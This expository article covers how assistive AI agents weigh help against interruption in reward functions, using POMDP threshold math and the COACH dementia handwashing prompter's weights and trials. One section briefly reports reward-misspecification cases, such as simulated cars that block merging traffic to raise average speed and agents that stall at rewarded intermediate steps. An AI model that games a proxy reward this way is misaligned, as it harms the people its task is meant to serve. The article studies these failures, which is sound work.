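# Encoding multi-objective tradeoffs in reward functions for assistive AI agents

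## How one reward function combines several objectives

An assistive AI agent is a program or robot that helps a person with something they are already doing or intend to do, such as taking medicine, washing their hands, steering a robot arm, arranging a meeting, or writing software. The agent must repeatedly choose whether to step in, ask, or leave the person alone. Stepping in may get the task finished, but it may also interrupt or annoy the person, or take away a job they would rather do unaided. Designers usually settle this conflict in advance by putting numbers on the things at stake and adding them up in a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. The agent has to maximise the total of these numbers over time.

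Researchers have long disagreed about whether a single number can represent several objectives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single signal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, accept that problems can often be converted this way in principle, but describe three situations in which conversion is a bad idea or cannot be done in time. The relative importance of the objectives may be unknown when the agent has to plan, people may be unable to quantify it, or the combined problem may be too hard to solve even when the numbers are available. Assistive agents mostly face the second difficulty, since few people can say how many interruptions they would accept to avoid one missed pill.

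### A reminder agent and its vocabulary

Suppose an agent runs on a tablet in the kitchen of someone who takes medicine every morning at eight. A motion sensor covers the area around the medicine cupboard. Every five minutes the agent gets a reading, "movement" or "no movement", and then either shows a reminder or waits. A *prompt* is any message, reminder or question that the agent puts to the user. Its *burden* is the attention or effort it takes from the user, or the annoyance it causes. Another consideration is the user's *autonomy*, their ability to act and decide without the agent stepping in. *Jogger*, by Kamar and Horvitz, describes a similar prototype for meeting reminders. It uses separate models to predict what a person may forget, how relevant the item is, and how disruptive the interruption will be.

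The standard formal language for such agents comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set it out for AI in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always sees the current state. In the kitchen, the relevant state is whether the person needs help, meaning that they have forgotten the medicine and will not take it without a reminder. If the agent could see this directly, its *policy* (the rule by which it chooses an action from what it knows) would simply be to remind the person when they need help and otherwise wait.

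The tablet has only the sensor. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In the kitchen, the belief state is one number, the probability *p* that the person needs help. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state contains everything useful in the agent's past actions and observations, so the policy can choose an action from the belief state alone.

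Rewards that arrive later usually count for a little less. The designer multiplies each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so choosing the factor also means trading off immediate benefits against later ones. A low factor favours getting the person to take today's pill over maintaining their own habit of remembering it next month.

### Weights and the weighted sum

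Roijers and colleagues begin with a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and define *scalarization* as the step that turns the vector into a single number. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which each objective's *weight* sets how much it counts relative to the others. The agent maximises the total. A simple version for the kitchen agent adds 10 points if the person takes the medicine that morning and subtracts 2 points for each prompt. The ratio of these weights sets the tradeoff, so one dose that would otherwise have been missed is worth five prompts.

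A weighted sum cannot express every reasonable preference. For example, on scales of 0 to 10 for help and quiet, a talkative setting of the tablet might score 10 and 0, a silent one 0 and 10, and a moderate one 4 and 4. If help gets weight *w* and quiet gets 1 − *w*, the moderate setting always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5. No choice of weights selects the moderate setting, even though many people might want it. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each mineral to richer sites with only one. A *budget*, a hard limit on a cost such as the number of prompts, can pick out the moderate setting because extra help cannot make up for lost quiet.

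### When a prompt is worth its cost

For a single decision, the weighted sum gives a very short rule. Let *b* be the benefit of a prompt that the person needs and *c* the cost of any prompt, needed or not. With probability *p* the person needs help, and prompting gains *b* − *c*. With probability 1 − *p* the person does not, and prompting loses *c*. The expected gain is

p(b − c) − (1 − p)c = pb − c

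which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 the threshold is 0.2.

The treatment of help as a bet of this kind goes back to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a paper that Mutlu, in a university course on interaction design, presents as the foundational framework for proactive systems. Horvitz gave a utility to each of four outcomes: the system acts or does not act, and the user does or does not have the goal that the system has guessed. Plotted against the probability of the goal, the expected utilities of acting and of not acting are two straight lines, and the threshold is where they cross. Write L for what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and G for what a wanted action gains compared with doing nothing. The crossing point is then

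threshold = L / (L + G)

In the kitchen L is 2 and G is 10 − 2 = 8, which gives 0.2 again.

To see how the rule behaves, suppose the person needs help on one morning in ten, so that *p* starts at 0.1. The sensor reads "no movement" with probability 0.8 if the person needs help and 0.3 if not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the new value after one such reading:

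p = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

A second reading of "no movement" raises *p* to about 0.44, assuming that the person's need does not change between readings and that the two readings are independent given that need.

| "No movement" readings in a row | Probability *p* of need | Expected gain from a prompt, *c* = 2 | Expected gain from a prompt, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
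| 0 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

On a morning without movement, the agent prompts after one reading at *c* = 2 and after two at *c* = 4, so doubling the burden weight delays the prompt by five minutes. The delay increases in steps. Every value of *c* from about 2.3 to 4.4 produces the same behaviour, while raising *c* from 2.2 to 2.4 delays the prompt by a full reading. A designer may therefore waste effort choosing between 3 and 4, or may not notice that rounding 2.4 down to 2 makes the agent prompt one reading earlier.

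Horvitz also added asking as a third option. An unneeded question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but asking helps less than simply doing what the user wanted. Suppose a short question from the tablet ("Have you taken your tablets?") gains 6 if the person needs help and loses 1 if not, while a full reminder gains 8 or loses 2. The agent should then wait if the probability that the person needs help is below about 0.14, ask if it is between 0.14 and 0.33, and show the full reminder if it is above 0.33. With the sensor readings above, it waits at first, asks after one "no movement" reading, and would go straight to the full reminder if it had two such readings.

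Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and then did nothing, opened a dialog, or brought up the calendar with a draft appointment. Users could keep the default utilities, change them, or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of utilities, even if the user never considered them. Setting the threshold for prompting at 0.4, for example, implies that a needless prompt is two-fifths as bad as a needed one is good, not counting the needed prompt's own drawbacks.

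### What the one-step rule leaves out

The threshold rule compares prompting now with not prompting, so it ignores the option of waiting for another reading before deciding. In the worked example, after one "no movement" and with *c* = 2, prompting immediately has an expected gain of about 0.3. If the agent waits for one more reading, there is a 59 percent chance that it will see movement, in which case *p* will fall to about 0.08 and the agent will rightly stay silent. There is a 41 percent chance of a second "no movement", after which a prompt has an expected gain of 2.4. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of about 1.0, more than three times that of prompting immediately. This assumes that a late reminder is as useful as an early one, which has a benefit of 10. If it is less useful, waiting is still better as long as the late reminder's benefit is above about 6.1.

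A POMDP includes this comparison automatically because it scores whole policies over time. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is only 65 percent reliable, the required difference rises to five. The rewards are identical in both versions, so the agent listens longer only because its observations are less reliable.

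This generality makes planning computationally harder. Most realistic POMDPs can't be solved exactly, and the approximations can change how an agent treats its user. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) modelled a robot arm that did not know which object its operator wanted, and chose actions as if all uncertainty would be resolved at the next step. An agent that plans this way never acts to gain information, so it never has a reason to ask. Javdani and colleagues considered this a benefit in their setting, since the operator supplied information constantly through the joystick and might find explicit questions frustrating. The same approximation would give the kitchen tablet no reason to ask, even though it hears nothing from the person for most of the morning.

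### Only the ratios carry a value judgement

Multiplying every reward in the kitchen example by three, so that a needed prompt adds 30 and each prompt subtracts 6, leaves the threshold at 0.2. The same is true for long sequences of decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists multiplication by a positive constant among the changes to a reward function that leave the set of best policies unchanged. The designer's judgement is therefore expressed by the ratio of the weights, here 5 to 1, which can be read as a tolerance for false alarms. At the threshold of 0.2, one prompt in five is needed, so the designer has accepted four needless prompts for each useful one. With *c* = 4, the designer accepts one and a half.

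The scale of the rewards does matter for the "Boltzmann-rational" policies analysed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). These policies choose actions at random but favour better ones, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage and on a fixed setting for how sharp the preference is. If the kitchen agent's expected gain from prompting is 0.29 and the sharpness is 1, it prompts 57 percent of the time. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, it prompts 95 percent of the time. The sharpness setting acts like one more weight, so a designer who rescales the rewards without adjusting it to match changes its ratio to the other weights.

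### Five places where misspecification can sit

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward function ranks highest and what the people concerned want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. The ranking that matters is the ranking of policies, because two agents can rank outcomes identically and still behave differently. In the kitchen, the agents with *c* = 2 and *c* = 4 both rank medicine taken without a prompt first, medicine taken after a prompt second, and missed medicine last. They behave differently because, under uncertainty, it also matters how far apart the outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that information about order alone is not enough when outcomes are subject to chance.

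The reward function can have a *missing objective*, something people care about that the sum leaves out. The kitchen agent's reward so far includes nothing for autonomy. Suppose the person values remembering unaided at 2 points. An unneeded prompt then loses 4 points instead of 2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and one reading of "no movement" no longer justifies a prompt. A user study by Javdani and colleagues seems to show a similar omission. They had expected speed to predict satisfaction. People grasped objects faster and with less input using their method than using a simpler one, yet tended to prefer the simpler one, citing a tradeoff between speed and control.

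A *poor proxy* is a measurable quantity that badly represents one the designer cannot measure directly. The tablet cannot detect whether someone swallows a pill, so it might count a tap on "done", but people tap "done" to make a message go away. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained simulated cars to merge onto a highway, using average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Small models merged sensibly, but larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes an agent stay at that step forever, because moving on to the real goal means a long stretch with no reward. A tablet that gets a small bonus for every acknowledged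 prompt could fail in the same way.

A reward function has a *wrong weight* when it includes the right objectives and measures them properly but trades them off at the wrong rate. Explicit weights seem better suited to exposing this fault than any other, and a little evidence suggests that it is also among the milder ones. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty reward functions across four simulated environments. Four had wrong weights, and in their summary only one of those four led to worse results on the true objective as the models grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or measured the right thing in too narrow an area, and four of them led to worse results. Nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves cannot establish that wrong weights are generally milder, and one of the supposedly harmless weights, in an Atari game, did lower the true score when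 the agent trained for longer.

Good weights are hard to get. Roijers and colleagues note that stating them means judging hypothetical tradeoffs, which people find harder than choosing between actual alternatives. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that asked users to put a dollar value on being interrupted at each level of busyness, and averaged those values over its forecast of the user's day. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) likewise makes the penalty for interrupting depend on what the user is attending to. If the person in the kitchen has a 70 percent chance of being idle, with a penalty of 1, and a 30 percent chance of being on the telephone, with a penalty of 6, the expected penalty for a prompt is 2.5, which is enough to hold the prompt back after one reading.

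An agent can also go wrong because its model of the user is wrong, even when every number in the reward function is right. Suppose the person likes to sit and read before breakfast, so that "no movement" has a probability of 0.6, not 0.3, when they need no help. One such reading then supports only *p* = 0.13, and it takes three to pass 0.2. The agent, still working with 0.3, prompts after the first. The fault lies outside the reward function, but the person with the tablet sees only too many prompts, and a designer who hears the complaint may well raise *c*. The prompts become rarer, but *c* now compensates for an error about one person's reading habits and will be wrong for the next user. Skalse and colleagues observe that methods for learning rewards from human behaviour are often open to a similar error, because they assume that people choose optimally or err in one particular pattern,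 and real people seldom do either.

Finally, the designer can make a *wrong choice of whose preferences count*. The person in the kitchen may set the penalty for a prompt at 4, while a daughter who lives elsewhere and worries about missed doses sets it at 1.5. The agent would prompt after one reading using the daughter's number and after two using the person's own. Both may be stating their preferences accurately, so better measurement will not decide between them. A single default for everyone also favours some users over others, because people differ in how disruptive they find phone interruptions. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) reports survey findings by Rosenthal and colleagues that some people are untroubled by interruptions at work that others find seriously disruptive. In care, interests can conflict within one household. The handwashing prompter in *Assisting Persons With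 Dementia During Handwashing* (Hoey, 2007) had to trade clean hands and the user's independence against the burden on the caregiver.

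## COACH: a handwashing prompter with hand-set weights

COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) watches a person with dementia through a camera above a sink and talks them through washing their hands. Researchers in Toronto built several versions in the 2000s. An early one followed hand-coded rules, and the ten people who tried it completed about 25 percent more steps without a caregiver's help. The rules did not account for camera errors and could not adapt to the individual. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart et al., 2005) replaced them with a POMDP and published its chosen rewards and costs, so anyone can work out the tradeoffs they imply.

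### What COACH knows and what it can do

COACH works from the camera alone because its designers could not expect people with moderate or severe dementia to press buttons on request. It can prompt, wait, or call a caregiver, but it has no action for asking the user a question.

Some state variables record where the user's hands are and whether the water is running. Others record the user's progress, including the furthest step reached, and COACH's recent actions, such as how many prompts it has given for the current step and how long it has waited since the last one. Another variable, Resp, represents the user's general responsiveness, which is either low or high. COACH cannot observe Resp, so it keeps a probability for it and updates this as the user reacts to prompts or ignores them. Together, the variables give just over 50 million possible states.

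Of the 20 actions, 18 are prompts covering six subtasks (water on, wet hands, use soap, rinse, water off, dry hands) at three levels of specificity, from "use the soap now" to "use the soap in the pink bottle on your left". The other two are waiting and calling the caregiver. Boger and colleagues assumed that the camera would locate the hands correctly 75 percent of the time and would otherwise report one of five wrong locations, each with a probability of 5 percent. They assumed the same accuracy for detecting running water.

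The model also needs probabilities for what the user will do next. In COACH, the longer a user has been stuck, the less likely they are to complete the step unprompted, and repeated failed prompts lower the chance that they will complete it at all. The designers chose these probabilities by hand. *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes* (Boger, Hoey and colleagues, 2006) describes the version without hidden variables, for which one author set the probabilities after watching a professional caregiver guide ten people with dementia.

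### The exchange rates

| Event | Reward | Rise in the chance of completion that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed | +300 | |
| Each step reached for the first time | +3 | |
| General prompt | −4 | 1.3 percentage points |
| Moderate prompt | −5 | 1.7 percentage points |
| Specific prompt | −7 | 2.3 percentage points |
| Call to the caregiver, as set for the evaluation | −1000 | none is large enough |

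The last column divides each penalty by 300 and ignores later effects. A specific prompt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a completed handwash by more than 7/300, or about 2.3 percentage points. Replacing a general prompt with a specific one requires a further gain of only one percentage point. These thresholds are very low. In the previous section, a dose was worth five prompts to the kitchen tablet, whereas in COACH a completed handwash is worth 75 general prompts or almost 43 specific ones.

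Boger and colleagues added the 3 points per step to reward partial success, but the amount is too small to have much effect. A general prompt carries a penalty of 4, so a prompt that gets the user through one more step, without improving the odds of finishing, loses a point even if it is certain to work. If COACH estimated that a user could not finish, and calling was ruled out, it would usually do best to stop prompting, even if a prompt would have got the soap rinsed off. Sensibly, COACH receives the step reward only when the user gets further than before, so it does not keep earning points from someone who keeps going back to the soap.

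Discounting also makes quicker completion more valuable, as Boger, Hoey and colleagues note. With a discount factor of 0.95 per time step, for example, delaying an immediate completion by one step would reduce its value by 15 points, more than the combined penalty for two specific prompts. A designer who picked that factor for convenience would have given the agent a strong incentive to hurry people who might have managed alone.

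### When a call beats another prompt

Unlike the other weights, the −1000 for calling a caregiver only switches an action off. Boger and colleagues wanted COACH to call a caregiver only when the odds of completion were too low or the expected cost of reaching it was too high. For the evaluation, however, they needed a system that never called, because the people judging its prompts were not supposed to know that a computer had chosen them. The weight therefore shouldn't be read as a judgement that fetching a caregiver is more than three times as bad as a completed handwash is good.

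For an ordinary cost, the rule is easy to derive. The model assumes that a call ends the episode with the task completed. Let *c* be the cost of the call, *q* the chance that the user would finish with further prompting, and *k* the expected cost of those prompts. Leaving out the small step rewards and discounting, calling gives 300 − *c* and prompting gives 300*q* − *k*, so calling is better when

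c < 300(1 − q) + k

Suppose that further prompting would incur a penalty of 20 points, equal to five general prompts. If the penalty for a call is 100 points, COACH should call when the user's chance of finishing is below about 73 percent. At 200 points, the threshold drops to 40 percent, and above 320, COACH should never call. At 1000, COACH should not call even for a user with no chance of finishing, unless the expected penalty for further prompting reached 700 points, equal to a hundred specific prompts.

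COACH can also prompt once more and call the caregiver only if that fails. A specific prompt carries a penalty of 7, and if it has a probability *r* of making the call unnecessary, it reduces the expected call penalty by *rc*. The prompt is worth trying when *r* is greater than 7/*c*. With *c* = 100 it needs more than a 7 percent chance of success, and with *c* = 50 it needs more than 14 percent. Raising the penalty for a call spares the caregiver but makes the user listen to more prompts that will probably fail.

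### Independence has no term of its own

The designers wanted COACH to preserve the user's independence, but the reward function represents independence only through penalties for prompts and caregiver calls. Boger, Hoey and colleagues explicitly equate allowing the user as much independence as possible with minimizing prompts and calls. Before discounting, COACH earns 318 points if the person completes all six subtasks unaided, 294 if it gives a general prompt for every subtask, and 276 if it gives specific prompts instead. If it calls the caregiver at the start, it earns 300 − *c*, which includes the same 300 for completion as when the person does everything alone.

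The penalty for each prompt therefore represents two objectives. Boger and colleagues penalized more specific prompts more heavily because they take more time. Hoey, describing a later version in 2007, kept the rising penalties but justified them by the feelings of reduced independence that such prompts cause. These objectives could easily diverge, since someone might not mind a long prompt but dislike hearing their own name followed by an instruction. The designer could only respond by changing the prompt's penalty, which would also change how COACH treats its length. The penalty is also a flawed proxy for independence because it doesn't apply to silence. A system that leaves a person standing confused at the tap forgoes the completion reward but scores perfectly on independence.

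### A wrong user model can pass for a wrong weight

Suppose that a specific prompt raises a particular user's chance of finishing by 2 percentage points. That is worth 6 points of reward and the prompt costs 7, so COACH should wait. If the designers have estimated the effect at 4 percentage points, COACH will count the benefit as 12 and prompt. It would have done the same with a correct estimate and a prompt cost of 3.5. More generally, if *d* is the true effect of a prompt and the designers overestimate it by a factor *m*, COACH prompts when

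300 × m × d > 7, which is the same as 300 × d > 7/m

so overestimating the effect of prompts has exactly the same result, for this decision, as making them cheaper. Nobody who watched this one choice could tell which of the two numbers was wrong.

A prompt cost that is too low makes COACH prompt everyone too often, while a wrong estimate affects only the users and steps it is wrong about. In one example, a user had reached the drying step and COACH had prompted them two time steps earlier. The POMDP policy, which tracked responsiveness with the Resp variable, repeated the prompt if it estimated that the user was probably responsive. Otherwise it waited, since a slow user might still be about to act. The MDP policy used the same prompt costs but had no estimate of responsiveness, so it repeated the prompt in both cases and risked annoying the slower user.

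The way Boger and colleagues chose their weights makes such mix-ups likely. They relied on brief conversations with caregivers, earlier trials, and the policies that numerous versions of the MDP produced. If the user model overestimated how well prompts work, those policies would have prompted too often, and higher prompt costs would have hidden the error, as they could for the kitchen tablet. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) similarly proposes removing an unnecessary handwashing prompt by slightly raising its cost. That may be the right repair, but it would also hide the error if the model underestimates people's ability to finish alone.

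It makes sense to check the user model before the rewards, because more of it can be estimated from data. Boger and colleagues could use 21 hours of video, covering 600 handwashing trials with human caregivers, to estimate how people respond, but they saw no comparable way to obtain the rewards from data.

### The simulation and the thirty caregivers

In 500 simulated runs of 60 time steps, the POMDP policy averaged 100.1 points. The MDP policy, which acted as if the most likely state were the true one, averaged 95.6. An agent that could see the true state would have averaged 134.2. The 4.5-point gap between the two policies roughly equals the penalty for one general prompt per handwash, or the expected reward lost when the chance of completion falls by 1.5 percentage points.

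That result supports planning under uncertainty but provides very little evidence about the weights. The same hand-set reward function was used to score both policies, in a simulation where users responded just as the designers had assumed. If the penalty for prompting had been set ten times too low, the POMDP policy would probably still have scored higher, because it was the one computed to maximise that reward with noisy sensors.

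In one study, professional caregivers rated both the MDP policy's prompting and a human caregiver's. An actor who knew dementia patients well played the user in 33 handwashes. In some, a caregiver with over 30 years' experience prompted him in her own way, and in the others she read out the prompts the MDP policy chose. A researcher entered the position of the actor's hands, so camera errors did not affect the results. Thirty other caregivers then watched videos of six handwashes, three of each kind, and rated them on five criteria, including whether the person had enough time before a prompt and whether the number of repetitions was right.

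The caregivers rated the human prompter higher on every criterion. The MDP policy had the better average in 28 of 150 comparisons, one for each caregiver on each criterion. Nobody suspected that a computer was involved. The study did not test the POMDP policy or its estimate of responsiveness, but it covered the timing and frequency of prompts, which depend directly on the weights. Caregivers often find it hard to put a number on such things and easier to judge a policy when they see one.

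Many of them also thought the user should turn the water on before hearing about the soap, because running water is a natural cue for the next step. Boger and colleagues traced this problem to the probabilities in the user model, not to the weights, and proposed changing those probabilities.

### A revised reward function

The system that real patients used two years later had a different reward function. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) kept the large reward for completion and the larger penalties for more specific prompts. It increased the penalty for prompting users who were aware of what they were doing, penalised calls heavily if the user was aware or responsive, and added a penalty for prompting twice in a row. The model also added hidden variables for awareness and overall level of dementia, and represented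 responsiveness on a finer scale. A call now took the user through a single step, so it no longer guaranteed completion as it had in the 2005 model.

This comes closer to valuing independence, because interrupting a capable person now carries a larger penalty than helping someone who is lost. It also makes the penalty depend on COACH's estimate of the user's awareness. Suppose a prompt carries a penalty of 4 for an unaware user and 12 for an aware one (these figures are only an illustration, because the published description is in words). If COACH assigns equal probability to the two, it should use a penalty of 8. But COACH treats a long period without movement as a sign of low awareness. An alert person who washes slowly will therefore come to look unaware, and the penalty for interrupting them will fall towards 4, which is too low even if the weights are exactly what everyone wanted.

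*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) handles independence differently from COACH. Its robot receives a relatively large penalty when a person with dementia finishes a subtask with directive help, its strongest form of assistance, and a smaller penalty when gentler help was enough. Unlike COACH's reward, this one also takes the person's mood into account.

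Hoey and colleagues compared their new policy with simpler ones in simulation, using the revised reward function to score them all.

| Policy | Average reward, weighted by the expected mix of users |
|---|---|
| POMDP | 4.8 |
| Hand-made thresholds | 4.6 |
| MDP policy applied to the most likely state | 2.9 |
| Always wait | 0.5 |
| Always call the caregiver | −105 |

The hand-made rule prompted users who seemed unaware and called the caregiver if they also seemed unresponsive. It scored almost as high on the weighted sum as the POMDP policy, which was designed to maximise that sum, and Hoey and colleagues report no significant difference between them. For the most capable and aware simulated users, always waiting scored 9.7, while the POMDP policy scored 8.3. COACH's needless prompts evidently lowered the score for these users by more than its help raised it.

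### Six people in a Toronto care home

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested this version with six residents of a long-term care facility, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. Two-week phases without and with COACH alternated, starting without it, so that each person could be compared with themselves. In the phases without COACH, a caregiver helped whenever she thought it necessary. In the phases with COACH, she watched from the hallway and came in if the system called her or if she was concerned for the person's well-being.

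| Participant | Steps without human help, out of 5: without COACH | With COACH | Caregiver interactions per handwash: without COACH | With COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (severe) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

The five people with moderate dementia completed about 11 percent more steps without human help, and their interactions with the caregiver fell by 60 or 66 percent (the paper gives both figures). S4 and S5 accounted for more than nine-tenths of that fall, since S3 and S6 had hardly needed help before. S8 kept the caregiver as busy as before because she regularly skipped the soap, ignored COACH's reminders and gave in only to a human voice. It is hard to see how she could also have completed all five steps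 without human help, but the paper's claim that four of the five managed without the caregiver depends on counting her among the four.

Only part of the gain came from the prompts. Over some 20 handwashes each, the moderate group completed about 46 more steps without the caregiver than in the other phases, but only about 25 of their steps followed a correct prompt from COACH. Some of the remainder may reflect the caregiver's move to the hallway. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH also helped by waiting, since people sometimes resumed the task on their own after a pause longer than most caregivers would have allowed.

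COACH's reward function penalized prompts because they might make the user feel less independent. The trial could not show whether this penalty was the right size, because it counted a step as independent whenever the user completed it without human help, even if COACH had prompted the user.

COACH gave 299 prompts, of which 147 were needed and 152 were not. It also missed 18 occasions when the user needed help. Needless prompts sometimes irritated and confused people, and confused people were less likely to finish even if the next prompt was right. The harm they did varied a great deal from person to person. One woman told the machine to shut up. S5, who was unusually obedient, followed wrong prompts as well as right ones and then had to repeat earlier steps, often with the caregiver's help. Missed prompts caused less frustration, but the user usually could not finish alone afterwards.

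A higher penalty for prompting would have reduced COACH's needless prompts but increased its misses. The soap step accounted for most of both, with 107 of the 152 needless prompts and 11 of the 18 misses. When the user had made no error, COACH wrongly prompted for soap 61 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the other steps together. It also missed 15 percent of real errors with the soap, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Because both kinds of mistake were concentrated in the same step, the weights were probably not the main problem.

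Mihailidis and colleagues traced much of the problem to COACH's belief state. More than half of the wrong soap prompts came after the user had finished washing, usually while they were drying their hands. COACH had correctly estimated that the task was complete, but over the next few seconds its belief drifted back towards unwashed hands. The designers had built in this drift so that COACH could recover if it wrongly estimated that a user had finished. Their fix was to end the session once the probability of clean, dry hands passed a threshold, which required no change to the reward function.

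Hoey and colleagues calculated how much reward COACH earned in the trial, using a human rater's judgement of what had happened. The average was 3.74, nearly 80 percent of the 4.8 in simulation, and they took this as a sign that their model was fairly accurate. COACH earned 11.77 with one participant, S3, who could already wash her hands. Without her, the average is 2.1, less than half of the simulated value. They continued to set the reward function by hand and named specifying it as one of the major remaining challenges.

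### Inferring what the user has forgotten

COACH's first user model sorted people into high and low responsiveness without explaining why anyone failed to respond. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give their assistant a model of the cause, in which people act sensibly on what they remember but have unreliable memories. The researchers call the assistant's decision problem an "assistive-POMDP". The hidden part of its state contains the user's rate of forgetting and what the user currently remembers.

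Zhu and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated maze. The user can look into a room to see an object and must then walk to whichever of two places holds the same object. At every time step, the user has a fixed probability of forgetting each remembered sighting. Simulated users who forget at a moderate rate look at the object for longer, those who forget faster go back to check, and a user with no memory guesses without looking. An observer can therefore learn something about memory from movements alone. To estimate a user's forgetting rate, Zhu and colleagues compared the observed moves with those predicted by each of eleven possible rates. After 45 steps, the average error had fallen by 90 percent. Similar rates can be hard to tell apart at first because they lead to similar moves.

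The assistant can do nothing, remind the user of something they saw, or suggest the next move. Its reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each hint, which is larger for a suggested move than for a reminder. After training, it rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave reminders and some suggestions to moderately forgetful ones, and relied more on direct suggestions for those who would forget a reminder almost at once. COACH could use Resp to decide how long to wait before repeating a prompt. The assistant can also use the rate of forgetting to determine which kind of help might work.

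The tradeoff is still set by hand, as it was in 2005. Zhu and colleagues say that the cost of a hint covers both the user's mental load and the computation needed to produce it, so one number again combines two unrelated things. The exact cost hardly matters for users with no memory or perfect memory. A user with no memory guesses right half the time, so a suggestion they accept at the junction adds about half of the task reward, and the assistant will give the hint at any cost below that. A user with perfect memory gains nothing from a hint, so any positive cost will prevent it. For moderately forgetful users, the size of the cost determines how often the assistant speaks.

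The users in these tests were all simulated, and they forgot exactly as the assistant assumed. They reacted to help according to a fixed rule, always believing a reminder and following a suggestion whenever they were sufficiently undecided. The real users in Toronto completed the step after only 30 of COACH's 147 correct prompts. S8 often understood the request and answered, "No thank you, I don't want to." A better estimate of her memory would not have helped COACH decide how to respond to these refusals.

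## Asking caregivers, designers and ethicists for the tradeoff

The people who know a task best often cannot assign weights to its objectives. Caregivers struggled to assign numerical values to COACH's prompts or to a partly finished handwash, but Boger and colleagues noted that they often "recognize a good policy when they see it". *Preference elicitation*, which means finding someone's weights by asking questions or observing choices, has to turn this recognition into numbers that an assistive agent's planner can use.

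### Caregivers correct a policy

Boger and colleagues planned to have caregivers criticise COACH's policy in detail, then change the reward function until the best policy was consistent with the criticisms. They compared this to revealed preference, by which economists infer what people want from what they choose, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

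A criticism of this kind can be written as an inequality. COACH earns 300 points for a completed handwash. Suppose a caregiver watches it give a specific prompt that it estimates will raise the chance of completion by 2.5 percentage points, and she thinks it should have waited. By her judgement, the penalty for the prompt should be more than 300 × 0.025 = 7.5 points, so the current penalty of 7 is too low. In another scene the estimated gain is 5 percentage points and she approves of the prompt, so the penalty should be below 15. Any penalty between 7.5 and 15 fits both judgements. To narrow the range, the designers can show her a scene in which the estimated gain is between 2.5 and 5 percentage points.

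These inequalities depend on COACH's estimates, which the caregiver never sees. She may have objected because she could tell that the man was about to reach for the towel himself. In that case COACH's estimate was wrong, and a larger penalty for prompting would change the reward instead of fixing the estimate. A similar mistake nearly happened with the caregivers who wanted the water running before any mention of soap. Boger and colleagues traced that complaint to the user model. If they had changed only the rewards, they would have needed something like a bonus for running water, which would have rewarded COACH for getting the tap turned on whether or not it helped the user.

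Criticism can also reveal an objective that nobody listed. Caregivers who rated the videos suggested a friendlier voice, some positive feedback, and a check on the water temperature before the person put their hands in. COACH's reward function contains nothing about scalding, and asking how much to penalize a prompt would never have revealed that omission. The raters also disliked that the system stayed silent when the actor asked where the soap was.

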